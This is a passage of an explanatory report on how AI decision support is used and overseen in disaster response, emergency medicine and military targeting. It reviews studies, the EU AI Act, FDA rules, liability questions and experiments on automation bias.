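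All three views allow software to sort posts. They differ more over decisions such as which patient gets the next ambulance. The oldest view would let software choose if it ranks patients better than dispatchers do. Someone who wants to reserve value judgements for people would object that the ranking makes one patient wait for the sake of another, and that a person should be accountable for that.

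### What the European academies recommend

SAPEA's review for the European Commission's emergency response centre concludes that AI is best at standardised tasks with a lot of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. These tasks include environmental monitoring, early warning and finding damage in satellite images. The review recommends leaving people in charge of morally difficult trade-offs and of work that depends on local knowledge, trust or empathy. It also advises against relying on AI in unprecedented crises, for which there are no training data.

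Some of these limits may not last. Microsoft's damage-mapping method and the AIDR platform for sorting posts are both trained on examples that people label during the disaster, so a lack of earlier data does not always rule out using AI. SAPEA acknowledges that research on language models in crises is sparse, and it borrows findings from other fields.

The argument for leaving moral choices to people does not depend on how well AI performs. SAPEA points out that many values are hard to formalise, that an AI system cannot take part in democratic debate about them, and that it may have no mandate to make such decisions. Officials get their mandate from voters or the law.

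Value judgements can also be hard to spot. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Both used the same data, but one used indicators chosen on the basis of theory and the other derived its weights statistically. Many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other. Nobody can measure vulnerability directly to check which ranking is right. An official who uses such a ranking to distribute aid therefore partly decides who gets it by choosing the software.

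The review distinguishes decision support, which keeps a person "in the loop", from software that acts on its own. A person "on the loop" watches such software and can step in, while a person "out of the loop" does not routinely supervise it. SAPEA found no evidence on which degree of control suits which task in crisis management, so its advice is based more on argument than on testing.

PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists the recommendations that accompany the review by SAPEA, which gathers evidence for the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors. One is that humans should remain at the centre of decision-making. Two more specific ones are that agencies should always consider what else they could do with the money and time an AI tool would take, and that they should train staff to use non-AI tools as well. This training matters because an office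 that can no longer keep its flood log on paper cannot really refuse its software's advice.

### The case for letting software decide

Human review can delay urgent help. In the earlier flood example, a filter passed on 585 of 10,000 posts, some of them from people who needed rescuing. If one person spent 30 seconds approving each post, the last would wait almost five hours.

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cranfield University in England, compared an AI system with 61 people who had experience of disasters. News coverage reported that the AI beat the people by 39%, so the study seems to provide stronger evidence against human control.

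Each simulated scenario had five steps. The decision-maker first judged whether a social media post was informative, then what kind of humanitarian information it contained, and then how severe the damage in a post was. The last two steps were to judge damage from a satellite image and from a drone image. At each step, a trained classifier gave the AI decision-maker a confidence score for every possible answer. The human participants saw only the posts and images.

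| Decision-maker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI decision-maker | 88% |
| Classifiers' top choice, with no separate decision-maker | 82% |
| 19 disaster victims | 66% |
| 12 people involved in managing rescue or relief | 65% |
| 30 volunteers | 61% |

The participants averaged 63.3%, about 25 percentage points below the AI's 88%. The 39% figure is the same gap as a share of the participants' score. The classifiers alone accounted for about 19 of the 25 points, so the structured method named in the study's title added only about six.

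An answer counted as correct if it matched the label in an existing dataset. Dcruz and colleagues call the labels on the posts noisy. They also merged some categories inconsistently, so a building with minor damage counted as having "major damage" in the satellite step and "no damage" in the drone step. The classifiers could learn such conventions from thousands of labelled examples, while the participants had only a short tutorial. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much training each had in the labelling rules.

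The scenarios were also unlike a real disaster. The software drew the item for each step at random, so the five items did not describe a single event. Participants asked for more data about 10% of the time, but each request lost them a point and gave them a different random item. In a real flood, a manager may need a second report about the same bridge.

The AI's results have problems too. The drone classifier recognised only 47% of the cases with destroyed buildings. The paper also reports that the AI got a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 test scenarios. That would make its average score at least 4.5, but the paper gives an average of 1.4.

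The study supports letting software do the first sorting of posts and images without a person approving every label. It did not test people working with AI help, or decisions such as whether to order an evacuation and whom to rescue. Dcruz and colleagues say that practical use would require legal and ethical checks, as well as safety mechanisms for decisions that cannot be undone.

### A flood evacuation, step by step

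Software can do some of the work behind an evacuation order well, but it cannot settle some of the choices involved. Suppose that at 5 pm the Arden River is threatening the district south of Mill Road in a fictional county. The emergency manager there can only recommend an evacuation, and the elected county executive has to order it. Who can order an evacuation varies from place to place.

| Step | Who or what does it | What happens |
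|---|---|---|
| Gather | Software and field crews | Software collects gauge readings and reports, and a crew drives to the bridge to check it |
| Predict | Flood model and forecaster | The model gives a 40% chance of flooded homes by 9 pm, and the forecaster checks it against the latest readings |
| Propose | Software and emergency manager | Software drafts routes and options, and the manager removes those that would not work |
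| Weigh | Emergency manager, with others | She compares the options and calls the nursing home and the bus company |
| Authorise | County executive | He signs the order, changes it or refuses |
| Answer for it | County executive, and the others for their own part | He explains the decision to residents and to any inquiry |

The difficult step is weighing the options. Suppose two buses can make one trip before the road floods, and can collect either 60 nursing home residents or 90 people without cars from a caravan park. If the district floods, 10% of the nursing home residents and 3% of the caravan park group would die if left behind. Moving the nursing home residents would itself kill 1% of them.

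| | Nursing home | Caravan park |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if they stay | 60 × 40% × 10% = 2.4 | 90 × 40% × 3% = 1.1 |
| Expected deaths from moving them | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deaths avoided by moving them | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Average years of life remaining | 2 | 40 |
| Years of life saved | 3.6 | 43 |

Given the same flood forecast, software that minimises deaths would send the buses to the nursing home, while software that maximises years of life saved would send them to the caravan park. A better flood model would make the numbers more reliable but would not show which measure the county should use. Some people would reject both measures, for example because they think causing a death by moving someone is worse than failing to prevent one.

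The manager may also find a way to avoid the dilemma, for example by persuading the school district to lend two more buses. The software can include this option only if someone has entered information about the school buses.

Afterwards, the executive answers for the order, the manager for whether her recommendation was honest about the uncertainty, and the forecaster for the forecast. The supplier may have to answer for a fault in the software. An inquiry can separate these responsibilities only if the county kept a record of what each person saw and when. The record should include the options that the manager removed, because the executive could not choose them.

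### When a human decision is more than a signature

If the executive receives the draft order two minutes before the buses have to leave, he can do little except sign it. To make a real decision, he needs enough time to read the proposal, ask a question and get an answer. The same applies to large numbers of smaller decisions. Someone with ten minutes to approve 300 proposed road closures has two seconds for each.

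He also needs information that does not come from the system he is checking. If he compares the proposal with a map that the same software produced, the two will match even when both are wrong. Calling the crew at the bridge is a much better check.

Competence includes knowing what the tool leaves out. The executive does not have to understand how the flood model works, but someone in the room should know that it does not account for releases from the dam. According to research on "meaningful human control" cited by SAPEA, people can keep control only over advice they can understand and question.

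Finally, the person making the decision must be free to refuse the AI's recommendation. A nurse may be formally allowed to override an alert, but if her hospital counts every override against her, she may not feel able to. She may also feel unable to refuse if she has no workable alternative, or if refusing takes 20 minutes of forms while accepting takes one click.

An agency can check its own records for signs that approval has become a formality. If 5% of a tool's 500 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who approves all 500 lets 25 wrong ones through.

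The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI that employers use to manage staff. They count software as making decisions if the person who formally makes them relies significantly on its output. This draft passage covers only employment, but the reasoning applies equally well to evacuation orders.

### The European Union's AI Act

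The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

SAPEA reads the article as a ban on leaving people out of the loop in high-risk uses. The article rules out systems that nobody can effectively oversee, but it does not require a person to approve each output. A dispatch system that acted unless a supervisor stopped it might therefore comply, if the supervisor could realistically step in. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

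The article puts most of the responsibility on the company that provides the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company cannot control whether a dispatch centre has enough staff at night. Making people aware of the bias may also do little, since in one trial physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice.

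High-risk uses include classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging patients in emergency care. These would cover software like the Copenhagen detector of cardiac arrests and the Swedish tool for choosing who gets the next ambulance. According to SAPEA, this list does not include general tools for early warning or situational awareness unless they directly affect dispatch. A damage map could therefore influence where rescuers search without having to meet the same requirements.

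The Act also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of software that organises job applicants' CVs in a searchable database without assessing them. By analogy, a program that only files call transcripts might be exempt, but one that flags a likely cardiac arrest would not be. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

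None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for emergency calls, dispatch and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
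| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use that are intended for public authorities | After a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public ambulance service that buys a call-analysis system in 2027 may be able to use it for about three years before the requirements apply. Ward alarms that need an outside safety assessment will usually follow the timetable for medical devices.

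One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Many crisis tools are also far from ready. SAPEA found that their training data are often incomplete or poorly documented, and developers and agencies have not consistently tested human oversight under stress.

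The 2026 regulation also relaxed a duty on staff competence. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### American rules for medical software and federal agencies

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from its control in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To be excluded, software has to meet four criteria:

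- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily use, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

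The last criterion makes independent information a legal condition, but it covers what the software allows, not what clinicians do. A tool could meet the criterion by showing all its reasons, even if the doctor has no time to read them.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Under the old version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends a particular approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. But the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical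 Decision Support Software* (2026) points out.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that such software still does not meet the criterion for recommendations. The FDA has said only that it does not plan to act, and it could reverse that policy without new legislation. The policy may also make automation bias more likely, because a doctor who sees one drug has less reason to consider others than a doctor who sees four.

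The National Law Review advises companies to expect device regulation if their software interprets signals or images, issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. A language model that comments on a written treatment plan and explains its reasons therefore has a fair chance of avoiding device regulation. The alert that read electrocardiograms and the Virginia display that used heart-monitor signals would not meet the first criterion for exemption, because both use signals.

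A separate policy, memorandum M-25-21, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum requirements for such systems or stop using them. They must test a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision must have a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases.

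The policy applies to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and veterans' hospitals, but not to a county emergency office or a private hospital. An agency might also argue that a damage map is not the "principal basis" for a decision because it is only one of several things its staff consider, even if they follow it nearly every time.

### Who is liable when advice is wrong

A clinician who uses AI is generally judged by the same standard as one who does not. In a negligence case, the court asks whether she acted as a reasonably competent clinician would have in the same situation, and whether any failure to do so harmed the patient. The details vary by country and American state, and courts have decided few cases about AI.

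| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | May be liable if a competent clinician would have noticed the error | Usually not liable, because she avoided the harm |
| Advice is right | Usually not liable, even if the patient does badly | May be liable if rejecting it was unreasonable and harmed the patient |

A cardiologist might rely on the summary described earlier, which listed two heart scans but left out the drugs the patient had started between them. If she refers him for a defibrillator he does not need and the operation injures him, she cannot defend herself merely by blaming the software. The court would ask whether a competent cardiologist would have opened the full record before making such a serious decision.

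The hospital may also be liable, because it is usually responsible for its employees' negligence and can be negligent itself. If it told doctors to rely on summaries, gave them four minutes per patient and ignored earlier complaints about missing drugs, it would have trouble putting all the blame on the cardiologist.

Claims against the developer depend more on where the patient lives. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission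 also proposed separate AI liability rules but withdrew them in 2025.

Rejecting correct advice can be risky for a clinician because the software records the rejection. Suppose a nurse dismisses a red alert at 2 am and the patient collapses at 5 am. The family's lawyer will have the times of the alert and the dismissal. The court should also consider what the nurse knew, including that six out of seven such alerts had been false. The family would still have to show that a prompt response would probably have prevented the harm.

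Staff who fear such cases could act on every alert, which would fill intensive care beds and leave less time for other patients. A clinician can protect herself better by writing a short reason for rejecting the advice, such as "patient examined, breathing normal, recheck in 30 minutes".

Public officials are usually in a different legal position. In the United States, governments are often immune from claims over policy choices such as whether to order an evacuation. The county executive in the flood example might never have to pay damages for sending the buses to the wrong place, so he would answer for it mainly to voters and a public inquiry.

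## How these settings differ from military command

Unlike a county executive deciding on an evacuation, a military commander may be deciding whether to attack someone, and an enemy may be trying to mislead the commander's software. Both still have to act quickly on incomplete information, often from a distant room where staff combine reports into one picture, so findings about AI in one setting can be useful in the other.

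### Shared origins and suppliers

Mica Endsley, whose definition of situational awareness most researchers use, has worked in both military and civilian settings. She served as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force and ran a company that designed operator interfaces for aviation, medicine, power plants and military operations. Her three levels of situational awareness apply equally well to a fighter pilot and a nurse, because they describe what a person understands without specifying what the person does with that understanding.

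Software has also moved between military and civilian settings. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the US Department of Defense, developed the Next-Generation Incident Command System, a web-based tool for sharing information during emergencies. *A software platform streamlines emergency response* (Gaines, 2025) describes how Californian responders used it in 2010 to share a wildfire's size, its rate of spread and the positions of their units. Rescue teams used it in a 2018 NATO exercise, and North Macedonia later used it to give the public a map of Covid-19 cases and health services. Gaines writes for the laboratory, and these examples don't show whether the system improved its users' decisions.

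Some companies supply both civilian agencies and armed forces. Palantir, which won the contract for England's Federated Data Platform, also supplies the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to combine data and identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of over 2,000 in the Iraq war. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab mapped earthquake damage in Venezuela, and *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) reports that Israel used an AI system powered by Microsoft to pick targets in Gaza.

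Sharing a supplier with an army could put a hospital at risk during a war. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions*, technology companies are normally civilian and protected from attack, but their infrastructure becomes a military objective if a warring party uses it to contribute effectively to military action and destroying it would give the other side a definite advantage. A data centre that served both an army and a hospital might meet this test. The attacker would still have to weigh the harm to patients, but the hospital would be wise to keep a copy of its records elsewhere.

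### Helping people and attacking them

Much military decision support serves purposes familiar to civilian agencies. Kahn and colleagues list moving forces, allocating supplies and prioritising medical care among its uses. The clearest difference is in targeting, where the decision is whether to use force against a person or a place.

Image-recognition software can identify an apartment block for rescue or for attack. People trapped inside may shout, phone or post their location so that rescuers can find them, whereas people who fear an attack have good reason to hide. A patient can also tell her doctor that a summary has left out one of her drugs, but someone whom software has wrongly identified as a fighter usually doesn't know about the mistake and cannot correct it.

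### An opponent who adapts

A river does not react to a flood forecast, but an enemy who learns what a tool can detect will change what he does. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect.

Suppose a tool detects 80 of 100 enemy vehicles in tests and raises 20 false alarms, so 80% of its alarms are correct. The enemy then hides half the vehicles completely and sets out 60 decoys that fool the software. The same software now detects 40 vehicles and raises 80 false alarms, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40% and only a third of its alarms are correct.

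A ward score that detects patient deterioration can also lose accuracy, for example when nurses change how they keep records, but patients do not try to evade detection as an enemy might. A hospital can therefore rely on last year's test results more than an army can, as long as it keeps checking them.

*AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Good models exist for how water flows, but accurate models and direct observations of human conflict are lacking, and data on combat are scarce. Software therefore cannot remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. Some civilian predictions have a similar weakness, such as how many residents will obey an evacuation order, but residents do not usually try to surprise officials, as an enemy may.

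### What the law asks

Medical law requires competent treatment and normally the patient's consent, and an official needs legal authority to order an evacuation. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander who plans to attack a building must determine that it is a military objective, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it would not be, the commander may lawfully attack even when expecting some civilians to die. Medical law does not allow a surgeon to kill one patient to benefit others.

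The ICRC holds that people have to make these legal judgements and remain accountable for them, but it accepts that software can help. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. The ICRC also recommends designing tools specifically to protect civilians, such as tools that recognise the emblems marking protected sites.

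The committee would not let anyone base a legal judgement on an AI system's output alone. Users would have to check the output against all other information reasonably available. This goes further than the American exemption for medical software, which depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation. The committee also wants armed forces to consider deliberately slowing down at some points to leave time for thought. It would exclude AI decision support from the command and control of nuclear weapons.

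These are recommendations, although the ICRC derives many of them from duties that already bind states. The committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued in *ICRC president* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council in November, that no technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control. New treaty rules have made slow progress. Gault reports that American and Russian diplomats weakened a UN agreement on autonomous weapons in September 2026. Such weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, so even a strong treaty on them might have little effect on decision support. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

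Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution against the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role, when in some cases the software seems to weaken it. The same caution applies to a hospital where doctors sign AI-written summaries without reading them.

### Who can ask for an explanation

When people are harmed, patients' families can complain to the hospital or go to court, and residents can question officials at a public inquiry, though these routes are slow and imperfect.

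The family of someone killed in an air strike usually has much less access. Military records are often secret, and the family may live under a different government from the one that ordered the attack. Explanations therefore go mainly to superiors, military investigators and legislators. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) gives legislators questions to ask American defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

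Nadibaidze and colleagues note that, without privileged access, it is hard to establish the exact role an AI system played in any particular use of force. Even specialists struggle to find out what happened with Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Gault, citing press reports, writes that the military did not thoroughly vet these lists. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds for each decision were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

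### Whether anyone can measure the results

Hospitals record deaths, so the CONCERN researchers could randomise 74 units and compare deaths between them. Nobody could ethically randomise real attacks to test whether software improves them. Reliable counts of deaths may also be missing. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) notes that official reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from American drone attacks, while independent estimates reach the low thousands. If the count is this uncertain, nobody can reliably calculate how often a targeting tool is wrong.

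The evidence about the software's errors is also one-sided. Investigators may examine a site after an attack, but they have less reason to check places the software advised leaving alone, so they may learn something about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

Armed forces can still test much of what they use. They could run a randomised trial of a tool for scheduling aircraft repairs as easily as a hospital could run one of a ward display, and they can rehearse other decisions in simulations. The ICRC recommends tests that include deception by an adversary and realistic civilian behaviour, followed by reviews after real use. It also recommends having a way to suspend a tool that proves unreliable. Civilian agencies also have gaps in their testing, since most damage maps have not been evaluated in a trial.

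### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm on a ward usually costs a nurse a few minutes. A false alarm in targeting can kill the wrong people. A variant of the cost-loss rule shows how much this affects the certainty a person needs. If F is the harm done by acting on a false alarm and M is the harm done by failing to act on a true one, acting does less harm on average when:

probability that the alarm is correct > F ÷ (F + M)

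| Decision | Assumed harms | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse checks a patient | A miss is 50 times as bad as a wasted visit | 2% |
| Commander orders an attack | A wrongful attack is 9 times as bad as a missed target | 90% |

A tool with 14% of its alarms correct, like the earlier ward example, would easily pass the first threshold and fall far short of the second. The numbers are invented, and the law does not reduce to such a formula. However, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

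Misses can also be catastrophic in war. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was about to attack them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Human control by itself therefore does not prevent such errors.

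In military command, an adversary may also respond to a mistake. CSET warns that faulty AI information could lead states to escalate a conflict without intending to. An unnecessary flood evacuation does harm too, but there is no adversary to respond to it.

### Where the contrast weakens

The differences do not always occur together. Soldiers rescuing people from a flood face no enemy and use a map for the same purpose as firefighters. They may still be under military command, and their images may come from systems whose output they cannot freely share with the county. For most questions about AI advice, though, their task matters more than their military status.

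Relief work in a war zone has a civilian purpose but takes place under military conditions. The ICRC treats AI in warfare and AI in humanitarian action as distinct areas, but the same information can serve both. A map of where displaced families are sheltering would help aid workers deliver food, but it could also help an attacker find the families. Warring parties may also plant false reports to steer aid towards places they control. A relief agency therefore has reason to share its information with fewer people than a flood centre would, even though this makes coordination harder.

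Hospitals can face attackers even in peacetime. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which used malicious software to lock computers for ransom, disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Staff know when a system has shut down and can switch to paper. If an intruder altered records instead, a risk score could stay green for a patient in danger, and a nurse might have no reason to suspect the score was wrong.

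Emergency services also receive hoax calls and faked photographs. Someone could post fake pictures of a flooded bridge to divert crews or attract attention. Hoaxers rarely have an army's resources or its reasons to keep studying one tool. They can still defeat a filter trained only on honest reports, so an agency should include deliberate deception in its tests. Sending a crew to look at the bridge exposes both honest mistakes and hoaxes.

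Rationing comes closest to the moral difficulty of military decisions. When two buses can collect either nursing home residents or families from a caravan park, someone may die because of the choice. Many people see an important moral difference between this and an attack, because the official does not want anyone to die, but the outcome for the person who dies is the same. Rationing can also distort the data. A doctor who knows that a score decides who gets the last intensive care bed has a reason to describe her own patient as sicker. If she does, the model receives misleading information even though no enemy is trying to deceive it.

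### Experiments on military decisions

Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that civilians are known to trust automated systems, especially when tired, stressed or hurried, and that soldiers are often in this position. His inference that soldiers also tend to trust these systems is reasonable, but direct evidence for it is limited.

Holbrook and colleagues had 135 people identify targets in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they could still tell to some extent which of their answers were right. Those who reversed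 their answers had been less confident to begin with.

The task was deliberately unlike real target identification, and the advice was no better than chance, which is far worse than an agency should accept. The result is therefore good evidence that uncertain people defer to advice, but weaker evidence of how often officers would do so.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the general public in nine countries. Each participant judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

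| Share of answers switched | All advice | Adviser "extensively tested" | Adviser still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Public | 11.6% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

The cadets switched less often and paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help people trust it appropriately, though they say they cannot prove this. (The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, of 14% and 23%, so the ratio between the groups is more dependable than the exact percentages.)

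Much of the gap could simply reflect the groups' different skill at the task. In practice rounds without advice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to accept help. The public also took the survey three years earlier, and one of the researchers works at West Point. Trained physicians still followed planted errors, which is another reason not to expect too much from training.

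Advice can also influence value judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

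The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. If the effect is real, software can still influence a moral choice that is left to a person. An official choosing between the nursing home and the caravan park should therefore see the case for each, rather than a single recommendation, before deciding.

### Which findings carry over

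| Finding about reliance on AI | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain people may accept wrong advice | Probably | It appears in medical decisions and simulated targeting |
| People also reject correct advice | Probably | Physicians did so, as did the crew of the Vincennes |
| AI and human advisers have similar influence | Plausibly | Physicians and two groups of cadets responded similarly to both |
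| A particular rate of following wrong advice | No | It depends on the task, the tool and the user's skill |
| Users learn from experience when to trust a tool | Often not | Military users may never learn whether the advice was right |
| Overruling an accurate tool tends to reduce accuracy | Only while the tool stays accurate | An enemy can make it less accurate |

When a tool is 90% accurate, a person can improve on it by overruling it only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. If an enemy's deception cuts the tool's accuracy to 60%, they need to be only just over one and a half times as likely. A habit of deferring that worked well in training could then become dangerous, and users might not know that the accuracy had fallen. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate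 tool than with one whose accuracy varied, so a long run of good results may leave users less prepared for deception.

Advice to distrust AI because enemies can deceive it would not suit a hospital ward where the tool is accurate and nobody is tampering with it. Nurses there could do more harm by ignoring correct warnings than by trusting the tool.

Military proposals for managing AI carry over to civilian settings more easily than measured rates do. CSET recommends training operators on a tool's limits, regularly recertifying units to use it, and designating an officer to record errors and harms. A large hospital could adopt all three measures. A county with one emergency manager could at least record errors and share the record with other counties that use the same product.

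Whether findings from one setting apply in another probably depends more on how similar the tasks are than on whether the users are soldiers or civilians. Neither an emergency manager reading a damage map nor a military image analyst can check a building as easily as a nurse can check a patient. Experiments on image analysts may therefore be a better guide to how people use damage maps than experiments on nurses. Researchers could test this by giving emergency managers and army officers the same map with the same planted errors.
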